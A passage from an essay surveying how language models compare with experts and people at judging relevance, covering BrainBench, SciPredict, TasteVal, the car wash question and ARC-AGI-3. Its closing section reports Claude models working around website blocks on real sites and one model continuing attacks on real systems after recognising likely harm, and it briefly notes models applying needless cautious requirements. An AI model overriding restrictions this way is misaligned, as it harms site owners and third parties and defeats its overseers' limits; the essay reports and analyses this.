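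Raventós and colleagues say it is unclear how these findings carry over to language, because nobody knows how to divide ordinary text into tasks and count them. Written text contains an enormous variety of relevance judgments, but it may still contain too few of the kind a new situation requires.

*Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) gives a reason to worry about that. Its small transformers developed richer internal representations when they trained on more kinds of mathematical task. But when they learned a new task from twenty examples, earlier training helped most if it had included a closely related task. The earlier task that helped them learn to find the number before a given number was finding the number after it.

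## Comparisons between language models and human experts

In most of the controlled experiments, the sources were simulated and their judgments were simple. Other researchers have asked human experts and much larger models to make the same realistic judgments. These researchers usually don't know what text the models learned from, so they compare the models with whichever experts they can recruit. Most of this work concerns scientific research, where people have to judge which details of a study affect its result and which experiments are worth running.

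### Predicting neuroscience results

Yudkowsky argued that a model trained on scientific papers has to predict results that the researchers couldn't predict. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) came close to testing this directly in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. Neuroscientists on the team took 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* had published in 2023 and wrote a second version of each. They kept the background and methods but changed the result, for instance by swapping the roles of two brain regions or replacing "decreases" with "increases", and made sure the abstract was still coherent. The test, called BrainBench, is to pick the real abstract from each pair.

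The human experts read both versions and chose one. The researchers worked out each model's choice from its probabilities, in four steps:

1. They gave the model one version of the abstract, after a short introduction describing it as part of a neuroscience publication.
2. For each token, they recorded the probability the model had given it on the basis of the tokens before it.
3. They averaged the negative logarithms of these probabilities, which gives the average prediction loss, and raised e to that power. The result is the text's perplexity, a measure of how surprising the model finds it.
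4. They did the same with the other version, and counted the one with the lower perplexity as the model's choice.

The perplexity of a text of t tokens is PPL = exp(−(1/t) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)). If a finding is four tokens long and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, its perplexity is 2.66. If changing the third token lowers its probability to 0.05 and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to 3.76, so the model counts as choosing the original.

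A model can use a detail to predict an outcome but fail to name that detail when asked what matters. Scoring by perplexity avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the model's answer to that question.

The experts were 171 neuroscientists, mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and faculty. They made 1,011 choices and were right 63.4 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. The fifteen models averaged 81.4 percent, and each beat the experts' average. Counting only people whose self-rated expertise on a given abstract was in the top fifth raised the human score to 66.2 percent. Base models did better than versions trained further for conversation, so the result doesn't depend on training beyond text prediction.

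To do well, a model has to use the details of a study that bear on its result. Accuracy fell sharply when Luo and colleagues gave the models only the sentences that contained the changed result. It also fell when the researchers swapped in sentences from other studies in the same subfield. The models were evidently using each study's particular background and methods, although we can't tell from the scores which details they relied on.

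Selecting the relevant details is easier in BrainBench than in a laboratory. Scientists write an abstract after they know the result, and they have room for little except what turned out to matter. They had therefore already narrowed down the details, with hindsight, before the models and experts saw them.

The models might also have read these abstracts in training. To check, the researchers measured how much ordinary compression software could shrink each abstract and how well the model could predict it. If a text is hard to compress but easy for the model to predict, the model has probably memorised it. The researchers found this pattern for the Gettysburg Address but not for the BrainBench abstracts.

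Models trained from scratch gave more convincing evidence. *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* (2024) used versions of GPT-2, a small and old model, trained only on neuroscience papers. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), Luo, Ramscar and Love did the same at three model sizes, using papers from 2002 to 2022. The smallest model, with 124 million parameters, matched the experts, and the largest, with 774 million, beat them.

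Luo, Ramscar and Love then reversed every paper character by character and trained the models again. The backward models were worse at predicting their text but did just as well on BrainBench. The researchers conclude that such networks pick up predictive patterns in any sufficiently structured input, and they warn against treating this success as evidence of humanlike processing.

A small network trained only on reversed neuroscience text predicted study results about as well as people who had spent years on such work. The network had no concern for the brain, so its performance is a problem for the view that judging what matters in a study requires concern. Dreyfus could reply that a typical study from 2023 resembles hundreds of earlier ones, so the situation wasn't really new.

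BrainBench's evidence is clearest for the first sense of exceeding, a higher average. Part of the models' lead could come from pooling many people's knowledge. If eleven experts each had an independent 63.4 percent chance of being right on every abstract, a majority of them would be right 82 percent of the time, about as often as the models. But pooling should also make the models do well on the same abstracts as the experts, and they mostly don't. The correlation between an abstract's difficulty for a model and for the experts was only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another.

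That low figure is partly noise, since only about five experts judged each abstract. So few judgments also can't show that a model was right where every expert would have been wrong. If models and experts miss different things, combining their judgments should help, and *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* develops a method for this.

### Predictions that need background knowledge

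Choosing between two results is much easier than predicting one without options. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about what an experiment would find, which specialists wrote from physics, chemistry and biology papers that appeared after March 2025. Some questions listed possible answers, while others required a number or a written explanation. Fifteen models scored between 14 and 26 percent, and a separate group of experts scored about 20 percent. The models generally did best when they could choose from a list and worst when they had to give a number.

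The experts were far better than the models at recognising which results were predictable. Their accuracy rose from about 5 percent on the outcomes they rated least predictable to about 80 percent on those they rated most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20 percent whatever rating they gave. A laboratory could safely skip some experiments on the experts' advice, though not many, because the experts' overall accuracy was only 20 percent, so at most about a fifth of their answers can have been in the group they rated most predictable.

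The BrainBench models' confidence matched their accuracy much better than that of SciPredict's models, and they were right more often when the two perplexities were further apart. This may be because SciPredict's models had to state their confidence in words. Luo and colleagues warn that answers in words may be less reliable than a model's probabilities.

SciPredict also includes a fairly direct test of relevance. For each question, specialists chose earlier findings relevant to the experiment. Giving these to the models raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. When the models wrote their own background notes instead, accuracy often fell, and it usually stayed low even when they also had the specialists' findings. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that models struggle to identify which prior knowledge would help.

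This is the best evidence in these comparisons that models select badly, but it isn't conclusive. The notes sometimes contained misleading assumptions as well as irrelevant details, and a false statement can do harm even when its subject is relevant. The models included Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which now have stronger successors.

### Predicting which research idea will work

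In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could predict which of two research ideas would work better, such as which of two tricks would more often get a chatbot to break its rules. The correct answers came from published experiments, and at least one idea in each test pair appeared after the model's training data ended.

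Their system combined a version of GPT-4.1, further trained on 6,000 older pairs and their outcomes, with a program that found and summarised related papers. It was right on 77 percent of 1,585 test pairs. Without the further training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52 percent, and other leading models of the time did little better.

For the human comparison, the researchers recruited 25 specialists in natural language processing, five for each of five topics. The specialists spent about nine minutes on each pair.

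| Who judged the 45 pairs | Correct |
|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 22 (48.9%) |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 (60.0%) |
| The system | 29 (64.4%) |

The system beat the best experts by two pairs, which could easily be luck. But the researchers identified the best experts from their answers on these same pairs, which makes them look better than they are, since someone would come first even if all five were guessing. The system's lead of seven pairs over the majority is more substantial, but the majority did no better than chance.

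The experts misjudged the relevance of mathematics. They tended to favour the idea with more of it, even when that idea was the worse of the pair, and the system didn't. Adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing idea didn't lead the system to choose it either. The system also scored 63.6 percent on 35 unpublished ideas, so it can't have relied on text about them.

The system had learned from the outcomes of thousands of comparisons, so it was more than a predictor of text. Outcomes correct a judgment in a way that other people's opinions can't. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also reports that small models trained this way predict at least as well as the strongest general models.

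Wen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 each pair in both orders and marked it wrong if its answer changed. Tossing a coin both times would score 25 percent under that rule, so GPT-4.1, which scored 52 percent, may have had some real ability beforehand.

### Choosing which experiment to run

A researcher has to think of experiments as well as compare two that someone else has proposed. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models think of experiments on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or adapting an existing model. They kept the tasks secret so that no model could learn about them.

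In each task, a Researcher, either a model or a human expert, described experiments and interpreted the results. The same AI model, the Coder, wrote and ran the programs for every Researcher, so programming skill made little difference. Each Researcher had 40 hours on one powerful AI chip and tried to get the highest score on hidden test data.

The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field, and none could use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt as the human standard.

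They then compared how much computing time the model and the best expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach their final score and the model matched it in 20, the model's multiplier on that task is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there were only eight tasks and the results varied greatly.

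In this comparison, a model beat the best available human on a demanding judgment that took days to make. The task involves judging relevance, because choosing experiments well means ignoring most of the things one could try. The comparison favored the experts, since the human baseline was the best of two or more attempts and the model's result was an average of several runs.

The experts were better at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest of them began by measuring how much scores varied when nothing had changed, and later dismissed any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result, and could treat a lucky run as a reason to continue in the same direction.

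A clear score after each experiment also made it easier to tell what mattered. Jaffe and Sherburn removed this score from four tasks, telling the models that a hidden score existed but not how it worked. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With four tasks, the fall isn't statistically significant, and the experts never attempted this version, so their performance might have fallen as much.

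None of the 540 model solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. Most of the better ones combined known methods. The experts' solutions contained no new components either, and 72 percent of them also combined known methods.

### Choosing what to work on

TasteVal gives models the problem to work on. Models do less well when they also have to choose the problem. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of one leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

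*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with a whole research community. The models searched the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals. The researchers then measured how closely the proposals matched papers published in those fields in 2026. As a benchmark, they also measured how closely the 2026 papers matched one another.

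The proposals reached about 26 percent of that human level for the literature they cited and 18 percent for their ideas. They often shared a problem or a motivation with a human paper but rarely a concrete approach. Generating more proposals helped little. Similarly, *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) found that models' ideas cover a substantially narrower range than people's.

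Matching what people did is an odd standard for a model that might do better than people, since a proposal with no human counterpart in 2026 could be a good idea that everyone had missed. Zhong and colleagues tested this by having experts rate proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The experts gave the proposals with no human counterpart the lowest ratings, especially for their chance of success. This is evidence against their being good ideas that people had missed, although reviewers can overlook an idea's value for the same reasons their colleagues did. The models included cheap, fast ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the strongest models might do better.

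The same difficulty is more serious in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), where human preference is the only standard. The test has 92 pairs of model-written AI safety proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the preference of experienced safety researchers on 60 percent of the pairs, while other researchers agreed with that preference on an estimated 77 percent.

The researchers hardly agreed with one another before they discussed the proposals in pairs (53 percent agreement). The final test includes only preferences they held strongly after the discussion, and the models had no such discussion. More fundamentally, if a model noticed a fatal flaw that all the researchers had missed, the scoring would count its answer as a mistake, so this kind of test can show that a model falls short of experts but not that it exceeds them.

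Baig and colleagues found a possible reason for the models' errors. When both proposals answered the same question, the models seemed to give too much weight to how well each one answered it, and perhaps too little to whether the proposal would work. Fable 5 reached 69 percent when the two proposals answered different questions.

### Relevance labels for search results

In search engine evaluation, a "relevance judgment" is a label saying whether a document is useful for a given search. Companies that run search engines collect these labels to find out whether a change improves the results. The person who typed the search knows best which documents are useful but seldom has time to label them, so companies usually pay other people to guess what that person would find useful.

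Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, gathered careful feedback from real searchers and used it to select a model and prompt whose labels agreed with it. The model's labels were as accurate as those of human labellers, and as useful for finding the best search systems and the hardest searches. Simple rewordings of the prompt changed the model's accuracy unpredictably, so the researchers still wanted reliable human labels to check it against.

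This is a real but modest success at judging what matters to somebody else. The paid labellers have concerns of their own but don't share the searcher's, so, like the model, they have to work out what a stranger wanted from a few typed words.

Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, and Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*, object that once a model's labels become the standard, nobody can show the model to be wrong. Suppose a model labels 1,000 documents as relevant or irrelevant and gets 900 right. A new search system gets 950 right, including 60 of the 100 that the model got wrong. The new system agrees with the model on 930 documents, so it scores 93 percent against the model's labels, while a copy of the model scores 100 percent despite being less accurate.

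*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) calls this problem circularity and offers two possible replies. The labelling model may be too expensive to use as a search engine, or it may have information that the search engine lacks. Either difference could stop the two from being effectively the same system. Even then, if the new system is better than the labelling model, its improvements will count as errors.

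*LLMs as Assessors* (2026) discusses the concern that a model may also give the right label for a bad reason. Clarke and Dietz cite Alaofi and colleagues, who fooled models into labelling documents as relevant.

Even a perfect labeller would solve only a small part of the frame problem. It receives one search and one document and decides whether they go together. In Fodor's view, no local test like this can determine relevance. If a radiographer searches for "preparing a patient for a knee MRI", a page about welding sculptures is irrelevant by any sensible labelling standard. But for the woman in the hospital, who welds sculptures, the page concerns the one detail that matters. A labeller would need her file to know that, and someone would first have to think of showing it the page.

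### How far experts can stand in for sources

The comparisons with experts differ in where the options came from, what settled the right answer and how the models had learned.

| Study | Who supplied the options | What settled the right answer | Model's training beyond predicting text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | The researchers | Published results | None, for the base models |
| Sehwag and colleagues | The researchers, for some questions | Published results | Yes |
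| Wen and colleagues | The researchers | Published results | Yes, including past outcomes |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | The model | Scores on hidden data | Yes |
| Zhong and colleagues | The model | Later papers and expert ratings | Yes |
| Baig and colleagues | The researchers | Experts' preferences | Yes |

In all of these comparisons, the experts are a sample of the people who might have written the training text, and the sample may not include the best of them. Suppose a model learned from notes by 10,000 radiographers, whose accuracy averages 63 percent and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points. If the model scores 80 percent, about 170 of the radiographers are more accurate. But a study that recruits 25 of them at random has a 65 percent chance of including none of those 170, and the model would then beat everyone in the study.

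An expert may also judge less well in a study than in their own writing. The specialists in the study by Wen and colleagues had nine minutes for each pair of ideas, while people who write papers about such ideas spend months on them. A model learns from the papers, so it could judge better than the specialists did in nine minutes and still judge less well than they did in their own papers.

Predicting new results avoids part of this difficulty, since no source contained the answer, but the model still chooses between options that someone else supplied. Whoever writes two versions of an abstract has already decided that the direction of this effect is the question to ask, and whoever pairs two ideas has ruled out all the others. The models that had to come up with their own options did well in TasteVal, where the goal was fixed and every experiment produced a score, but poorly in IdeaTaste,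 where they also had to decide what was worth doing.

The models' training also complicates the comparison, because only the base models in BrainBench and the small models in its follow-ups were close to pure text predictors. Opus 5.5 has had extensive further training, including reinforcement learning, so its judgment need not come from the text it learned from. It also learned during the test, because every experiment in TasteVal gave it a fact about the problem that nobody had written down.

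## Tests in which the decisive fact or rule is not stated

In most of the comparisons with experts, the text included the details that decided the answer, but people often ask questions that leave out the most important detail. In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots about wanting to wash a car and added, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" All four recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

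This is a small example of the frame problem. The question leaves out the fact that the car has to be at the car wash to be washed there, just as the river puzzle leaves out the oars. It does include the short distance, which would usually be a good reason to walk. To answer correctly, a model has to think of the unstated requirement and treat it as decisive despite the short distance. Reporting bias makes this harder, since hardly anyone writes that a car has to be at the car wash.

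Almost everyone who wrote the text that models learn from knew this, so a model that answers "drive" has only matched its sources, while one that answers "walk" has done worse than they would. Whatever causes that error could do more harm in situations nobody has written about.

### How models and people answered

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question ten times for Opper, a company that sells access to many models. Five models were right every time, and 33 were never right. The reason given in most of the wrong answers was that walking such a short distance saves fuel.

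Some right answers were no better reasoned than the wrong ones. Sonar, a model from the company Perplexity, at first recommended driving because walkers burn calories and producing their food causes pollution. In the ten repeats it made the same argument but recommended walking. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

People get this question wrong more often than one might expect. When 10,000 of them chose between two buttons, 71.5 percent correctly chose "drive". Only seven of the 53 models did better. Some people may have clicked without reading, but this would explain all the wrong answers only if 57 percent of participants had clicked at random, so some people probably read the question and still got it wrong.

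Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, studied the mistake more closely in seven models whose probabilities anyone can inspect. They used six phrasings each of the car wash question and two similar questions, one about filling up at a petrol station 50 metres away and the other about replacing a flat tyre at a shop 80 metres away. The models had to answer without first writing out any reasoning, and the researchers compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive".

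Six of the seven models preferred walking in every phrasing of the car wash question, while the seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving in every phrasing. Across all three scenarios, the six models gave 9 correct answers out of 108, and GPT-OSS-120B gave 16 out of 18.

### Whether the requirement settles the answer

GPT-OSS-120B's answers seem to take into account that the car has to be there. To check, Li and colleagues varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for both this trip and one to a coffee shop, which doesn't require a car.

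A sensible adviser would tell someone going for coffee to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far. Distance shouldn't affect the advice to someone going to wash their car, because the car has to be at the car wash. If that requirement determined the model's answer, a graph of the model's preference against distance to the car wash would be a flat line on the side of driving.

None of the seven models produced a flat line. In each of them, the preference for walking to the car wash faded with distance in much the same way as the preference for walking to the coffee shop (the correlations ranged from 0.80 to 0.97). The requirement only lowered the whole curve by a roughly constant amount. The researchers measured preference as ln P(walk) − ln P(drive), so a score of 4.9 means odds of about 130 to 1 in favour of walking. Four of the models compare as follows:

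| Model | Odds of "walk" for coffee 10 m away | Odds of "walk" for a car wash 10 m away | Shortest distance tested at which it would drive to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 4,400 to 1 | 130 to 1 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 450 to 1 | 11 to 1 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100 to 1 | 15 to 1 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 to 1 | 1 to 8 | 10 m |

The requirement divides Qwen3-32B's odds of walking by more than thirty, but those odds start so high that the model still recommends walking. GPT-OSS-120B only slightly prefers walking even when the coffee is ten metres away, so a shift of similar size is enough to make it recommend driving, which is the right answer. It does so without treating the requirement any differently than the other models do.

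All seven models weigh the need for the car against the short distance, as if a car wash could be so close that the car wasn't needed. Someone who understood the situation would ignore the distance. A single question can't reveal this difference, because a model that just tends to recommend driving gives the same answer as one that has taken the need for the car into account.

These are fairly small models, and they had to answer without reasoning first. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the engineer Chris Hay says the models that fail are typically smaller or have their "thinking" setting switched off.

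### Requirements applied where they don't hold

Larger models that are allowed to reason do much better on such questions, but they may succeed partly by always choosing the more cautious option. Li and colleagues tested this with 100 pairs of everyday questions. In one pair, changing a single word replaces a couch with a lamp, which is light enough to carry. A model that judges relevance well should change its answer when the requirement no longer applies.

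The researchers calculated what they call selectivity, which is how often a model chose the cautious option when it was necessary minus how often it chose it when it was unnecessary. A model that always chose the cautious option would be right on every question with a real requirement but have a selectivity of zero. The researchers tested ten models, and the table gives results for four of them and for the people who had checked the questions.

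| Who answered | Chose the cautious option when necessary | Chose it when unnecessary | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |

Nine of the ten models were less selective than the raters. The comparison somewhat favors the raters, because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which at least four out of five raters agreed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since these tests in July 2026.

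Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but in almost a fifth of the cases without one, it acted as if there were one. These false alarms are also errors of relevance. A radiographer who X-rayed every patient's eyes would never miss a steel splinter, but would not be judging which patients' histories matter.

When the models missed a requirement, it was usually that something had to be at the destination. They chose correctly in 73 percent of trials with this requirement, compared with at least 92 percent for every other kind. For example, when someone wanted new tyres fitted at a shop across the street, the average model recommended driving only 46 percent of the time.

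Telling a model about a requirement can make it apply the requirement too widely. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to mark answers to these questions. When its instructions mentioned the requirement from the first version of a pair, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the second version as wrong. When it received only the question, the correct answer and the response, it marked all 480 responses correctly.

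### What a better prompt can do

A model that overlooks a requirement may lack a fact or may have failed to use one. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested the effect of supplying the facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was wrong in all 20 trials when given only the question, and also when the prompt told it to act as an expert adviser. When the prompt added that the user owned a Honda Civic and had parked it in the driveway at home, the model was right in 6 of 20 trials. It still recommended walking in the other 14, although it had the facts it needed.

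Jo got much better results with a different addition, which told the model to describe the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering, a method that job applicants use to structure interview answers. Nothing in this instruction was about the car, but the model was right in 17 of 20 trials. In all 17 it had described the task as one about the car, such as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it had described it as getting the person there.

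Whenever the version with the extra facts failed, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, and the model always corrected itself. This is good evidence that the model could recognize the requirement and that the difficulty was in selecting it, although the question almost gives the answer away.

In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo gave the short reasoning prompt to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was right in all 100 trials. Jo then put the same method inside a job-interview coaching app's prompt, which had grown to more than 60 lines. The model was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another.

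Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer first and reason afterwards. In one answer from the app, the model recommended walking, worked through the four steps, noticed that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the condition with no correct answers, none of the 20 responses mentioned that the car had to be there. The long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate, which may have made it worse at answering the question. Jo didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without any instructions, so we can't tell from its 100 correct answers how much the reasoning method helped.

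Li and colleagues tested whether general advice makes models more selective. They told four models to think step by step, to list the conditions for reaching the goal, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of these twelve combinations of model and prompt clearly improved selectivity, and only by 0.04. When they instead asked DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most obvious resource was missing, it applied absent requirements 31 percentage points more often. Prompting a model to look for hidden requirements can easily lead it to find them where none exist.

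### Whether the models lack relevance or fail to use it

The six models that recommended walking gave some weight to the purpose of the trip, but not enough to change their recommendation. A trip to the car wash lowered their preference for walking. Distance had a larger effect, since hiding it moved all six towards driving, while hiding the purpose had smaller and inconsistent effects. These six models best support the interpretation that models fail because they have no sense of what the task requires, but the effect of the car wash is evidence against it even for them.

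Another interpretation is that the models contain the relevant knowledge but don't retrieve it. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, using 1,145 impossible requests. Some depend on a tool that can't do the job, such as a slotted spoon for carrying water. Others assume that a lighter works fifty metres under water, or that buying umbrellas today could prevent yesterday's rain. Each request includes numbers that suggest a calculation, and a model passes only if it identifies the problem and declines to produce a plan.

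The best of twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8 percent of the time, and eight models passed less than 30 percent. The models did worse on requests that contained more numbers. Sometimes a model detected the problem but helped anyway, as GLM-5.1 did on 44 percent of the requests.

Wu and colleagues then retested four of the models on the cases in which those models had noticed the problem and helped anyway. When the researchers pointed out the problem or asked about the relevant fact by itself, each model got more than 90 percent of the cases right. The researchers conclude that the models had the knowledge and that the framing of the task suppressed it.

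That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because in all these cases the model had already shown that it recognized the problem. Wu and colleagues didn't repeat the test on cases where a model had shown no sign of noticing the problem, where it might really lack a sense of relevance. They also chose and rewrote the requests to make a strong model fail, so the low scores don't show how often models make such mistakes in everyday use.

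Performance also depends on how far the question narrows the choices. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most selective model in the tests by Li and colleagues but passed only 14.4 percent of the time in those by Wu and colleagues. Among other differences, Li and colleagues offered two options, one of which was right. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the user asked for a plan, and the model had to identify the request itself as the problem.

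Some people blame the car wash question itself. People normally ask whether to walk or drive only when both would work, so a cooperative listener might assume that the car is already at the car wash or that the user is only going there to ask about prices. In IBM's article, the researcher Marina Danilevsky says that a model that always asked users what they meant would drive them crazy.

This objection is reasonable, and checks by Li and colleagues give it some support. They planned to keep only questions that people rated at least 4 out of 5 for naturalness, but lowered the threshold to 3 because no question that met their other criteria scored that high. However, if a model had assumed the car was already at the car wash, its answer would presumably mention that, but the wrong answers are about fuel and exercise. Most people also answer the question as intended, though they may have an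 advantage if they recognize it as a riddle and look for the catch.

The best interpretation is that the models have the relevant knowledge and it influences them, but something more conspicuous often outweighs it. This is less serious than a complete lack of relevance, because training or a good prompt might fix it. But in a new situation, there may be nobody who knows that the model needs reminding of a fact. A radiographer who remembers the danger of steel only after somebody mentions the welding has still failed to notice the danger unaided.

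A correct answer to the original car wash question is now little evidence that a model can judge what is relevant. According to Danilevsky, models have learned the question from internet discussion, so the answer may come from somebody's post.

### Choosing a route to the library

*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) gives models a task based on the frame problem. The model plays a city guide and gets ten facts about the city, including that it has an old café, a broken-down car, an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, and mimosas in bloom. A visitor wants to go to the library, and the model has to explain which facts affect the route and which it can ignore. The task then adds that a path has closed and that the visitor also wants to take a train to a museum.

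Oka ran thirteen models five times each. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6 points out of 60, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 41, and most of the small models scored close to zero or in the teens and twenties. Oka suggests that the best models may be acquiring the abilities needed to handle the frame problem.

People have written a great deal about problems like these, which weakens the test. Travel advice often covers closed roads and delayed trains, and philosophers have published hundreds of discussions of the frame problem itself. A model can recognize a collapsing building as relevant and flowers as irrelevant because many writers have already made that judgment. Oka doesn't mention this possibility when discussing the study's limits.

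The prompt also removes the hardest part of the task. Dennett's robots had to find the fact about the bomb among everything they knew, while Oka's models received ten facts and an explicit request to sort them. The prompt doesn't say where any of the places are, so there is no correct route to check an answer against. GPT-4o marked all the answers, including its own.

### Games without instructions

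A test can avoid familiar material by using invented worlds. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation did this in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of games whose rules and goals are not stated. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing on the screen indicates which shapes are obstacles, tools or decoration. The player has to find out what matters by acting and watching what changes.

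The designers excluded words, numbers and familiar symbols such as keys, so players can rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough to teach the basic moves, and later levels combine what the player has learned with new elements. The designers also ran programs that made random moves for up to a million steps, to make sure no later level could be won by luck.

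*Schema* (2026), a study of AI systems that learn how such worlds work, reports that 25 of the 135 games are public. The foundation keeps the other 110 private for official tests and competitions.

*VISTA* (2026), which describes another system for playing the games, explains that a player's score depends on the number of moves as well as on winning. An AI gets 100 percent for a level if it uses as many moves as first-time human players, and up to 115 percent if it uses fewer. An unfinished level counts for nothing, and later levels count for more. The penalty for extra moves is quadratic, which makes trying everything a poor strategy, as it was for Dennett's robots. An AI that takes 40 moves where people took 20 gets (20/40)², or 25 percent.

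People can solve all of the games. In March 2026, the best AI systems scored below 1 percent. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 percent with a version suited to OpenAI's models. With the suited version, Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96 percent of levels, if that figure refers to its best run. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100 percent with such software by December. The winner of a separate competition for systems that can run offline scored 72.56 percent.

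Astra's two scores differ because one version of the software retains more of the model's earlier work. The standard version passes on only the notes the model saves, while the other also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

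Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, gives too much credit to this surrounding software, which developers call a harness. Preserving a model's reasoning gives it no information about the rules of a game. The lower score may even reflect a difficulty with relevance, because a player who has to choose what to write down before understanding the game must guess which observations will matter later.

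The early human lead may have come partly from the first models' trouble seeing the coloured grids, as well as from trouble working out what was important in them. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt the logic of five of the public games as closely as possible, using short strings of text instead of grids. In these versions, people no longer needed fewer moves than the models.

Astra's result is the best evidence so far against the claim that finding what matters in a new situation requires having concerns of one's own. ARC Prize expected players to choose their targets partly from their "own intrinsic drive". Astra worked out what to aim for, although nobody had written about the games ARC Prize withheld and no prompt stated the goal. ARC Prize reports that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves.

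But these are small game worlds designed to be understood. Most things on the screen are there for a reason, and every move gives the player new evidence about what they do. A radiographer reading a file can't experiment in this way to find out whether an old job matters. OpenAI also trained Astra with reinforcement learning, and nobody outside the company knows how many similar games Astra practised on. The foundation had found signs that models were familiar with its earlier puzzles, when Google's Gemini 3 used the right number code for the colours without being given it.

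The comparison is also with the median player. A model that uses fewer moves than the median player may still use more than the best one, so the comparison does not show that the model exceeds everyone, even in the most modest sense.

### When a model notices a restriction and carries on

Outside games, a decisive fact may be that someone doesn't want the task done. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

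This may be a failure to judge relevance. Suppose a website blocks automated visitors from submitting a form. A system trying to submit the form can mistake the block for one more technical obstacle, like a slow-loading page. The user doesn't explain that a block means the owner has refused permission, because most people would take that for granted. A model that treats the block only as an obstacle makes much the same mistake as one that treats the car wash only as a place fifty metres away.

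It may also be a failure of motivation. The model could recognize that the block is a reason to stop but carry on anyway, because its training rewarded finishing tasks more than respecting limits. In that case, a better sense of relevance wouldn't help.

An experiment on some earlier incidents suggests that the problem, at least in one case, was motivation. In September 2026, Anthropic examined cybersecurity exercises in which Claude models had acted against real systems. Researchers edited one transcript to add stronger signs that the exercise was affecting the real world. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm had become more likely, so it had evidently picked out the fact that should have stopped it, but it kept attacking. In other cases, the models did try to stop.

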